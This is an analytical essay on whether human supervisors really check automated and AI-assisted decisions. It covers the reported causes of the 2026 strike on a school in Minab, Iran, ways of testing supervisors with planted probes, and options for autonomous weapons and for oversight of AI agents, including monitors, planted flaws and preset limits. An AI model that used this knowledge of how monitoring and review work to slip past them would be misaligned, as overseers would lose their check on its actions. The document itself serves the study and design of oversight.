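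In 2019 one US analyst flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times, adds that people reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. In Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), a US official similarly said that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

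Repeated reviews add little if each reviewer works from the same old record. A building could pass five reviews and seem thoroughly checked even if nobody had compared it with a new photograph. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Kaine (2026) asked how analysts can formally report concerns about a target and what happens when they do.

The base was probably on a list of targets that the military had built over decades. Albergotti reports that Central Command maintains this list and that military lawyers examine it. But once a target is in the database, it may go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike, according to a former official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The final reviewers therefore had to catch anything that had changed in the years since the base was listed.

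On February 28, bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. The school's staff heard the news and called parents to collect their children. Some families were still waiting or on their way when the missiles hit.

A preliminary US inquiry soon pointed to outdated data. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore report in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* that Central Command had used such data to create the target coordinates. Other details are less certain. One person told the Washington Post (2026) that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but didn't know whether the military had confused the two.

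Cooper later told a congressional committee that the attack on the school was the only one of 39 reported attacks on schools and health facilities that "correlated" with a US strike. He also described the site as an active Revolutionary Guard base, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*. His description does not explain why the target developers didn't know about the school. President Trump said he did not think the United States was responsible.

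### The warnings that commanders bypassed

The most serious allegation came from CNN in July 2026. Its sources said the military's databases displayed warnings that information about some Iranian targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. Cohen repeats the allegation in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a follow-up report for CNN. Two sources said the commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that this had directly contributed to the strike on the school.

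According to a Chinese summary of CNN's first report, written by Yuan (2026) for the Xinhua news agency, Pentagon leaders pressed officers to supply targets quickly in the last stage before the war and for weeks after it began. This left analysts time to update only the records of top-priority targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and posed the most direct threat to US forces. When the war started, many lower-priority records were still out of date, and some relied on ten-year-old information.

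Reviewers had more records than they could check in time. It made sense to start with missile launchers, because a launcher can move overnight and kill Americans the next day. The mistake was to treat unreviewed records as ready to use.

Fixed, lower-priority targets can usually wait. An analyst could have reviewed the building in Minab if the strike had been delayed by a week. Commanders may have had good reasons to hit many sites at once, before Iran could respond, but no public account explains why this building had to be one of them. The building's record may have been old partly because the Defense Intelligence Agency had long paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to Iran's navy, as The New York Times (2026) reported.

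If CNN's sources are right, this was also the reverse of automation bias, because people overrode a correct warning on the screen. Training reviewers to be more sceptical of software would not have helped. A database that blocked the release of outdated targets until someone had checked them might have helped, provided that commanders could not easily switch the rule off.

These claims come from unnamed people, some of whom may want to shift blame to their superiors. The Pentagon has said only that the investigation is continuing.

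### Whether AI was to blame

Many people suspected AI at first, because Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude and Anthropic had just fallen out with the Pentagon over military uses of it. Albergotti's sources blamed people. They said AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets, whereas this target was a known building on an old list. Officials told reporters that an AI targeting error was unlikely, according to Just Security.

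Albergotti argues that AI might even have prevented the strike, since software can compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Reviewers who saw something odd could request such a comparison, though it is unclear whether anyone did. A reviewer with an outdated record had little reason to think anything was odd, and a comparison run only on suspicion won't catch mistakes that look normal.

Other accounts give Maven a larger role. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes reports that Maven took the wrong classification from the older database and that nobody verified it. On this account, a system built for speed passed along a mistake that no language model had made. Analysts quoted by the BBC also warned that the military's use of Maven leaves little time for "meaningful verification".

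Palantir, which makes Maven Smart System, says the military is responsible for how it uses the system's output. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's UK and European business, told the BBC that "there's always a human in the loop". That may well be true, but the phrase also covers officers who spent 20 seconds on a target.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that the main problem is the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, whether or not it includes AI. One of her examples is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian passenger plane in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had labelled the plane as a fighter jet, and the crew believed the label despite evidence against it. In the Minab case, by contrast, the commanders reportedly ignored a correct warning.

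The public evidence suggests that old data and human decisions were the direct cause. Nothing published so far shows that AI chose the school. AI could still have contributed indirectly, because planners who can prepare 1,000 strikes for the first day need many more current records than planners who can prepare 100. Former officials similarly said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

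### Early use of Maven in Somalia

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting safer overall. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examines this question in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's early software in December 2017 to detect people and vehicles in drone video. Shabibi finds that harm to civilians rose after the software was introduced, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

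The analysis is weak evidence that Maven caused the harm. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so Shabibi could not compare strikes with and without it. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and strikes became more frequent, which alone could have raised casualties. And the software used in Iran in 2026 was much more advanced. The analysis is a better reason to doubt claims that AI had already made strikes safer.

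Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which detection software created work for supervisors. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said that the men were farm labourers driving home from work, but the US military rejected the claim of civilian harm.

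Once the vehicle was found, someone still had to judge whether the people inside were a threat. If software finds twice as many vehicles, a commander has twice as many of these judgements to make, and some are urgent.

### Fewer people to protect civilians

While the pace of targeting rose, the Pentagon cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. According to Cooper, Central Command's civilian-harm team went from ten people to one. The Intercept reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025.

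One person reviewing all 13,000 targets in 38 days, working eight hours a day without a break, would have had 84 seconds for each. Ten people sharing the work would have had 14 minutes per target. The team may never have been meant to review every target, but checking even a tenth of them would have been a full-time job for one person, at 14 minutes per target.

The cuts also affected the lists of places the military should not attack, such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the centre, told Associated Press that the cuts had stopped the centre's work on updating those lists, which people at the Pentagon already knew were out of date.

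The Pentagon has tried to speed up some of this work with AI. In an Army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to assess civilian risk by 97%. That could greatly help a small team, but the figure measures only speed. An assistant that relies on the same old records could still reach the same wrong answer.

A full team might not have saved the school. A former Pentagon official told Associated Press that the strike was a natural result of the cuts and of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. But the building had been a school for years before the cuts, and the centre had not corrected the record when it had more staff. A current official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. More people would probably help only if they could see the target records and delay a strike.

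### What Central Command did afterwards

Cooper sent a memo to the whole command on May 26. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reports that he told troops to distinguish fighters from civilians and to "exercise judgment before you employ your weapons". A spokesman called the memo a "general reminder". Public accounts of any change in how Central Command vets targets are hard to find, though the command may have made changes in secret.

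A reminder alone would do little about the reported causes. It would not give analysts more time, connect the 2019 note to the target database or stop a commander from bypassing a warning. Cooper said in May that Central Command had only one active investigation into civilian casualties from the campaign, while Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents. Investigating so few possible mistakes will make it hard for Central Command to learn which of its checks are failing.

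In April, a general from outside the command submitted findings on the Minab strike. Cohen's sources said Central Command then restricted access to the interviews, even though they might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. The sources also said nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. Another official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years.

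The Pentagon had still not published its report in mid-October, and officials reportedly planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to *Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay* (2026). The report's findings could change parts of this account.

### Applying the checklist

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The five requirements for a supervision post help to show what was missing in each case:

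| Requirement | Gaza, according to the officers | Minab, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Time to examine each case | No, about 20 seconds | No, for lower-priority targets |
| Independent information | Officers did not have to use it | It existed, but target developers did not have it |
| An alert supervisor | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ability to stop the action | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, by refusing approval |
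| Freedom to refuse | Doubtful, because of pressure for targets | Doubtful, because of pressure for targets |

Timing the reviews would have quickly revealed the problem in Gaza, but it might not have revealed the one in Minab. A reviewer could have studied the official record for an hour and still approved the school as a target. Five minutes with a recent image might have raised doubts, since Yuan reports that a satellite image from December 2025 showed people playing in the schoolyard.

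The last row is the least certain because the reports do not describe what happened to people who refused, and pressure to produce targets does not prove that anyone punished them. Kaine's questions about how analysts can raise concerns are therefore important.

None of these accounts reports that the reviewers were tired. They describe too little time, weak checks, disconnected databases and pressure from above, all of which could cause the same mistakes in well-rested reviewers. The school was also hit on the first of the 38 days of strikes, before the campaign could have worn anyone out. Staff may have worked long hours while preparing for the war, but the military has not published their rosters.

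Better rest would not have put the 2019 note into the target database or given anyone more than 20 seconds to check a name. Fatigue might have mattered more in the campaign's fifth week. To find out, investigators would need to know when reviewers last slept and how long they had been on duty, and to compare their mistakes at the start and end of the campaign.

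## Testing whether the supervision is real

A company can find out before a disaster whether its supervisors read what they approve. It can mix test cases with known answers into the real work and count how many the supervisors catch. Approval records alone can't show this, though many organisations have little other evidence.

### Why approval rates prove so little

If one alert in 1,000 at the invented post is dangerous, a perfect crew would refuse only about 43 in the month, so its approval rate would be almost the same as that of a crew that approved every alert without reading it. The difference is even harder to see over a single day, because about a quarter of days would have no dangerous alerts.

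The Cipher Brief recommends treating approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a warning. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI models that write, defend and test software, suggests comparing how often people override the machine with how often it is known to be wrong. People who never override a machine that makes mistakes are probably not reviewing its work. But a crew could match the machine's error rate without reading anything, by refusing a few alerts at random. Probes expose this:

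| What the crew does | Real alerts approved | Probes caught, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully and catches 90% of dangers | 99.9% | About 54 |
| Approves everything unread | 100% | 0 |
| Refuses one alert in 1,000 at random | 99.9% | Almost certainly 0 |

A manager could instead re-check alerts that the crew has approved, but if the crew catches 90% of dangers, only about one approved alert in 10,000 is a mistake, and re-checking 10,000 takes 500 hours. The company should still record mistakes that people find later, including when they were found and how serious they were, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes. Unlike probes, these mistakes are real, but the record leaves out any that nobody has found yet.

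### Fake threats at airports

Airports have the most developed system of probes, which are fake threats inserted into screeners' X-ray images. The technology, called threat image projection, usually adds a gun, knife or bomb to 1% to 4% of bag images. A screener who presses the alarm button learns at once whether the threat was fake, and if it was, examines the bag again without it. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message also appears if the screener fails to respond in time.

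The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold. But a low score could be bad luck, since some fake threats are much harder to spot than others. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined this problem in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), using data on about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

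They first measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. They split each screener's results into two halves and checked whether the people who did well on one half also did well on the other. Reliability rose with the number of probes, as a standard formula predicts:

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability]

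Here k is the number of probes in the new test divided by the number in the original. If 100 probes give a reliability of 0.7, 200 give 0.82.

About 100 fake threats per screener were enough to reach a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for rough comparisons, as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%. Decisions that affect somebody's job need at least 0.8, which took 159 fake threats per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when 82% of screeners had seen fewer than that. The number rose because average scores improved and bunched near the top, which made screeners harder to tell apart. They may have become more skilled, or started to recognise the pictures.

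Buser and colleagues then compared these scores with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests on average. They estimated that a screener whose score on fake threats was one standard deviation above average would pass about 85%. The scores therefore help predict how well screeners detect real items, but screeners caught a larger share of the fake threats than of the real items. A manager can use probes to compare shifts or weeks, but a crew that catches 90% of probes may not catch 90% of real dangers.

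The airport's system also had no usable record of false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would have scored 100%. A company should include some harmless probes that look suspicious, to tell whether its supervisors are good at spotting danger or just quick to raise the alarm.

### How many probes a test needs

If a crew catches every probe, the highest miss rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is:

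highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of probes)

If a crew catches every probe, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of probes. With no misses in 60 probes, the miss rate is probably below 5%, because a crew that really missed 5% would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. A single miss in 60 raises the limit to almost 8%, and the crew would need 93 probes in total, with no second miss, to bring it back to 5%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 probes without a miss.

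Comparing two periods takes many more:

probes in each period = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of probes caught in the two periods. The number 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a crew catches 90% at the start of a watch and 80% at the end, the manager needs 196 probes in each period to detect the drop. A drop from 90% to 85% would take almost 700 in each. The formulas assume that probes are independent, but results from the same supervisor tend to be alike, so a real test needs somewhat more.

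### Probes at the invented post

The post will run for only a month, so it makes sense to use 4%, the highest rate common at airports. That adds 2.4 probes to the 60 real alerts each hour and raises the share of time supervisors are busy from 60% to about 62%.

The crew would see 60 probes in 25 hours. A quarter of all probes would fall in the first five minutes of a 20-minute watch and a quarter in the last five, so the company could compare these two periods after about two weeks. Comparing the first and last hours of a shift would take four weeks, almost as long as the post would last. The crew would see about 400 probes each week, enough to show whether it catches many fewer in the fourth week than in the first.

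The company could not rank its 34 supervisors fairly, because each would see only about 51 probes in the month, half of what the airport needed for even a rough comparison. But a handful of probes can be enough to identify someone who doesn't read the alerts at all. A supervisor who normally catches 90% of probes has a one in 100,000 chance of missing any particular five in a row. The chance that anyone on the crew would miss five in a row by bad luck during the month is under 2%.

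Probes in the queue test only the supervisors. If an agent deletes files without raising an alert, the supervisors have no chance to refuse. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts the share of AI agents' activity that reaches dedicated human safety review at less than 0.01%. It proposes planting flaws throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the people. It also proposes timing each stage, from the agent's action to the warning, from the warning to the review, and from the review to the repair. A company could run a few of these wider tests on a copy of its servers. Wherever it plants a probe, approving the probe must do no damage.

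### How probes can mislead

Supervisors may learn to recognise the fakes. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners examined images from an airport where about one in six fake threats looked artificial. Some seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, but this made no measurable difference to detection. Others lay at an odd angle to everything around them, and screeners caught these more easily. The overall effect was small. The researchers estimate that without the badly aligned images, the miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

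The problem was much more common when the system added a threat to loose items in a tray (45% of images) than to a bag (7%). The researchers recommend using moderately cluttered bags. Supervisors could similarly spot a fake request from an AI agent if it contains a server name nobody has seen before, so altering copies of real requests is a safer way to make probes. The company should also keep replacing probes that everybody catches.

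Even realistic probes change how people work. At a 4% rate, supervisors would see 40 probes for every real danger, so they might reasonably guess that anything alarming is a test. They should know that probes exist but be told which alerts were fake only after they decide. Airport screeners can wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contained no fake threat. Probes also make targets more common, so a crew that does well during a week of testing may not do as well once the probes are removed.

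The people who run the tests may also have reasons to want good results. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit of US airport screening, local staff had been running covert tests of their own screeners. When an outside contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports, screeners did worse at most of them. Local staff had struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap later narrowed, which officials attributed to better communication with local managers about the results. GAO also found that almost 14% of airports had sent headquarters no data on fake threats in 2013, partly because new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software.

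Good Morning America recalls an ABC News report that government teams got weapons or explosive materials past US screeners 95% of the time in 2015. Those results show why probes on a screen cannot replace tests of the whole system. They don't show that the screeners were inattentive, because the tests also covered the machines and procedures.

Outside the security field, *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information. Someone outside the supervisory post should choose the tests and keep the results.

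### Other measures and what they miss

Probes take time to accumulate, so a manager also needs faster signals. Each of them can look fine when supervision is poor:

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the evidence | People who leave the file open and think about something else |
| Overrides by hour of shift | A crew that stops refusing late at night | Whether the refusals were right, and whether fewer bad alerts arrived |
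| Requests for more information | People who never look beyond the summary | Whether they looked at anything useful |
| Short reaction-time test | Sleepiness at that moment | Careless approval by people who are wide awake |
| Physiological signals | Changes in alertness during the watch | What the person understood |

Decision time is the easiest of these to collect. If a quick reader needs two minutes to read the evidence, the manager should look at the share of approvals that took less time, because an average can hide them. Speed isn't always bad, though. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new screen design helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A manager who had only the times and confidence ratings would have thought supervision had improved.

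Overrides at the invented post are too rare to reveal much about particular hours. A perfect crew would refuse about 43 alerts in a month, which is a monthly total of between five and six for each hour of the eight-hour shift, so a fall from six to three could easily be chance. An override can also serve the wrong purpose. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations from software than unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

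Requests for more information are a good sign only if supervisors ask for the right things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed faults that caused no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have revealed them.

A short reaction-time test can help a manager decide whether someone is fit to start a watch. The manager should compare each person's score with their own rested score, since some people are naturally slower than others. The manager should repeat the test during the shift, because a sleep debt may not show at the start.

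Sensors can monitor the supervisor throughout the watch. In the laboratory, wearable sensors combined with eye tracking can estimate mental workload with over 90% accuracy. Fatigue is harder to measure. Jahanpour and colleagues found no agreement on how to assess it in drone operators. Some of the brain signals that researchers use to measure mental fatigue also change with sleepiness, which calls for a different remedy.

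### Monitoring the supervisor

There is a good case for using workload data to decide who gets the next alert. Most software that sorts alerts ranks them only by how risky they look, as if the person reading them always had the same capacity. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a system for a submariner who watches for cyberattacks while helping to track other vessels. The system would estimate workload from the submarine's own data, counting it as high if, for example, the crew was tracking more than 15 contacts or had manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. It would then hold back low-value alerts, but would become more cautious whenever outside communications made an attack more likely.

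The submariner would not have to wear anything, which is an advantage. But Conklin and colleagues have not tested whether these data predict how well people review alerts, and they say the thresholds need calibration. They also recognise that hiding alerts at busy times could teach people to approve whatever is left. Their design therefore keeps the hidden alerts for a later audit and regularly sends some cases to a person anyway.

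Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, argues against monitoring operators' bodies and minds. An employer may collect data to prevent fatigue and later use them for promotions or discipline. Employees can't freely refuse monitoring when their boss asks for it. Software trained on neurotypical people may misread others as distracted or overloaded, and operators often can't see why the system has taken a task away from them. Longo also warns that constant measurement makes the human look like the least reliable part of the system, so more automation seems the natural solution.

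These objections are strong, and they apply to probes as well as sensors, since some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A supervisor who could be penalised has a reason to look for fakes instead of real dangers, or to warn colleagues when a test is under way.

Individual scores can also distract from the real cause. EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients automated debt notices. Many employees processed the notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. Probes would probably have shown that the employees missed errors, but retraining them would not have changed the targets. When someone misses an alert, EDPS suggests asking why the organisation let so many alerts build up, rather than why that person failed to catch one.

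The invented post doesn't need sensors, because the number of open alerts and the time since each person's last break are enough to decide who should take the next case. The company should report probe results by hour, week and workload. It should show individual scores only to the supervisor concerned and a trainer, keep them out of decisions about pay, and delete them when the post closes. But it needs to act when a supervisor misses five probes in a row, because a supervisor who doesn't read the alerts puts other people at risk.

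### When to act on the results

The company should write its rule before the first shift, when nobody knows whom it will inconvenience. If it accepts a 10% miss rate on probes, it can treat 11 or more misses in a day's 60 probes as an alarm. A crew whose true miss rate is 10% would trigger the alarm by chance about once a month, while a crew that misses 20% would trigger it on about two days in three.

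| Result | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| A supervisor has been awake for 17 hours or reacts much more slowly than when rested | Relieve them at once |
| A supervisor misses two probes in one shift | Give them a longer break and a reaction-time test |
| A supervisor misses five probes in a row | Take them off watch and find out why |
| The crew misses more probes late in a shift or late in the month | Add staff, and shorten shifts or give more days off |
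| Approvals become too fast to be real checks whenever the queue grows | Slow the system now and add staff |
| The crew misses 11 of 60 probes, with no pattern by person or hour | Slow the system until the cause is clear |
| Rested supervisors still miss too much at the busiest times | Slow the system or send them fewer alerts |

By chance alone, someone on the crew would have two misses in a shift about every other day, so the company must not blame anyone who is given the longer break. The company also needs someone available to take over. If nobody can relieve a tired supervisor at 4 a.m., the company should slow the agents that night instead of waiting for more data.

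## Choosing what to do when the tempo exceeds the crew

Suppose the company gives its agents more work, and the alerts at the invented post triple from 60 to 180 an hour. If the five people on watch stay 70% busy, they have 70 seconds to review each alert, but a proper review takes three minutes. To review every alert properly, the company would need 13 people on watch, 20 present to allow for breaks, and about 102 on the payroll, up from 41 for the original load.

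Hiring and training another 61 people would probably take longer than the month the post exists, so the company has to find another solution. Most of the options involve people checking less.

### Slowing the system down

Five people who are 70% busy can review 70 alerts an hour. The simplest option is to limit the agents to that rate and make them wait before they do anything else risky. People still review everything, and nobody has to trust new software. But if approvals are the bottleneck, a month of work will take about 11 weeks.

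A cap on alerts can fail if it doesn't also limit the actions behind them. The Cipher Brief recommends limiting how many "priority" alerts each person receives in a given period. That protects the person, but if the system still acts on the cases nobody sees, those cases go unsupervised without anyone having decided that they should. Agents may also combine ten deletions into one request, which reduces the number of alerts but not the amount to check. The company should therefore cap the hours of review that the agents generate.

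Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that armies may need to design and use autonomous weapons at human speed, because earlier planning cannot replace control during use. Whether they can depends on who sets the pace. A commander bombing fixed buildings can usually wait a week, but one under attack by drones cannot slow the attack down. At many overloaded posts, someone in the same organisation chose the pace and could lower it.

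### Showing people only some of the cases

The company could instead keep the agents at full speed and let software choose which 70 alerts an hour people see. Merging duplicates is the safest start. If one network failure sets off 30 alerts, one person can often deal with them together. Once duplicates are merged, the software still has to approve some alerts that no person has read.

If one alert in 1,000 is dangerous, the post will receive about 130 dangerous ones in the month. Suppose the software passes 95% of them to the supervisors, who catch 90% of what they see. About 19 get through, compared with 13 if people had carefully reviewed everything. Sorting therefore allows six more failures in exchange for 61 fewer staff, which may be a good trade if the failures are cheap to repair but a terrible one otherwise. It also makes dangerous alerts less rare among those people see, about one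 in 410 instead of one in 1,000, which makes them easier to catch.

The 95% figure is invented, and a real company would not know its own, so someone has to check the sorting. Planting dangerous test alerts before the sorting happens works much better than re-reading a random 1% of the alerts that the software approved. Re-reading would take about 40 hours a month and have only a 6% chance of turning up even one dangerous alert. If the company plants 60 test alerts and all of them reach a person, the software is probably missing fewer than 5% of dangerous alerts. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the agents or the sorting software.

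The measure the software sorts by also matters. The Cipher Brief recommends that systems attach confidence scores to their recommendations so that people can concentrate on the doubtful ones. This can fail, as in an example from Devitt (2023), *Meaningful Human Command*, in which a sensor reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck when it is looking at cardboard wheels that the enemy put there to fool it. The score measures how well the image fits what the software has learned, and an enemy can exploit that.

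Possible harm is a safer basis for sorting actions than the agent's own confidence, because people can check it without relying on the agent's self-assessment. An agent that is 99% confident about deleting customer records should still have to wait for human review.

### Setting limits in advance

People can also decide beforehand what the system may do without approval. The company might let its agents delete up to 50 files in a test folder during the next four hours. If permissions like this covered 110 of the 180 alerts, the crew could review the other 70.

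The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding limits of this kind on weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it reasons from the fact that the user does not choose the particular target or the exact moment of a strike. The weapon fires when its sensors detect something that fits a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. A commander therefore has to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active.

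Nobody can foresee everything an autonomous weapon will meet unless the number of possible strikes is small. A weapon that searches ten times the area for ten times as long has roughly a hundred times as many chances to meet something its commander did not foresee. The ICRC would limit the type of target, the area, the duration and the scale of the operation, and would keep these weapons away from civilians. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the user cannot predict.

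Limits on the type of target work best for things that are always military, such as an incoming missile or a warship. They work badly for a house that soldiers have occupied, because it is a target only while the soldiers are using it.

Armed forces already work within many of these limits. According to an earlier edition of the same paper, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), most autonomous weapons operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out, and almost all have a supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC wants to keep that supervisor in addition to the preset limits, so an army that cites the limits as a reason to remove supervision is following only part of the proposal.

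Preset limits can fail even when people choose them carefully. The ICRC warns of hacking, false signals, enemy deception and unexpected interactions with other weapons, all of which are more likely in war than in a test. The wrong object can also match the target profile. A limit on scale still limits the damage, because an agent allowed to delete 50 files can wrongly delete at most 50 before someone has to check.

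### Writing the commander's decisions down

Devitt proposes a more detailed kind of advance decision for machines that act too fast for people to follow or too slowly for them to keep paying attention. In an "advance control directive", a commander would record what a machine may do when nobody can supervise it. Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

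The commander would first work with lawyers, engineers and other experts in a slowed-down simulation of the operation to examine the machine's decisions one at a time. The directive would then set out the permitted missions, the terrain and weather assumed for them, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the machine must keep. The commander would sign the directive and be accountable for the result.

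Like other early decisions, examining simulated decisions in advance gives people more time. A team could spend ten minutes on each of 500 simulated decisions by spreading the 83 hours of work over several weeks, whereas people might have half a second for each of the same decisions in the real operation.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is not encouraging. A lot of evidence suggests that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition can change quickly and in ways nobody discussed. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not revise or depart from what they authorised.

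That reply is only half convincing. Obedience does not help in a situation nobody planned for, whereas a doctor can at least notice that the directive no longer fits. The directive therefore needs a rule for anything it does not cover. For the company's agents, the rule can be to stop and ask. Missile defence has no such safe default, because holding fire can also kill people.

Devitt expects armed forces to build up a library of directives and update them as they learn more. That would save a lot of work, but a directive can go out of date, just as the record of the school in Minab did, so each one should have an expiry date.

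### The case for letting the machine act

All of these options keep a person involved somewhere. The argument for removing people from individual decisions is strongest when a large attack leaves only seconds to respond. Suppose 100 drones cross the last stretch before a town in one minute, and each of five operators needs ten seconds to approve an intercept. They can approve 30. Seventeen operators could approve all 100, but if each drone is in range for only four seconds, no number of operators could approve an intercept in time. Requiring approval would then let drones through to kill some of the people the requirement is meant to protect.

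Ukraine's Octopus interceptor addresses this problem because it can fire within fractions of a second under rules that people set beforehand. Its targets have nobody on board, so wrongly shooting one down will usually do less harm than letting an attack through.

Ukraine also has too few people for the alternatives, so advising a frontline commander to add another shift of supervisors is useless. The Cipher Brief reports that frontline units have 50% to 60% of the soldiers they should, and some have as few as 30%. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that 200,000 troops are absent without leave and that two million men are evading mobilisation. A Russian drone unit called Rubicon hunts the operators who remain, and one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. Wounded soldiers wait one to three days for evacuation.

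An attack drone can cost as little as $400. Ukraine set aside $2.8 billion for them in 2025, enough at that price to buy seven million, or about 800 for every hour of the year. Ukraine's Avengers software also identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for people to review.

If supervisors have no time to read what they approve, their approval delays the system without checking it, and it makes an operator look responsible for a decision that was really the commander's. The Cipher Brief suggests that it may sometimes be more ethical to admit that people cannot keep up. That seems right, because nominal supervision can be worse than none if everyone else relaxes, believing that somebody is checking.

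These arguments justify Octopus better than they justify removing supervisors in general. Danger to operators is a reason to move them somewhere safer, and Fedorov's near-term goal is to let them control drones from anywhere in the country. Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days under remote control. Jamming can cut the link to an operator, so some drones need to finish an attack by themselves, but many do not.

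People could also review every asset in the Avengers figure. Twelve thousand assets a week is 71 an hour, and giving each of them ten minutes would take about 17 people on watch at any time, day and night, each busy 70% of the time. Finding those people would be hard for an army this short of soldiers, but the speed of human reactions is not the obstacle. This workload does not require Ukraine to take the decision to strike away from people.

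### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft, shows how automation can go wrong even where there is a good case for it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. CNAS's *Patriot Wars* identifies the aircraft as a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18.

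The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had classified one of the aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radar. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot crews had weak links to other sensors, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

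That way of working would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the crews faced nine missiles among some 41,000 friendly flights.

This ratio explains how a very accurate system can still be dangerous. Patriot wrongly shot down only one aircraft for every 20,500 friendly flights, but it had so few real missiles to shoot at that two of its 11 targets, or 18%, were friendly. To judge whether an automatic weapon is safe, an army therefore has to consider what else will be in the sky. Octopus should be fairly safe where nearly everything overhead is a Russian drone, and less safe where Ukraine flies many of its own aircraft.

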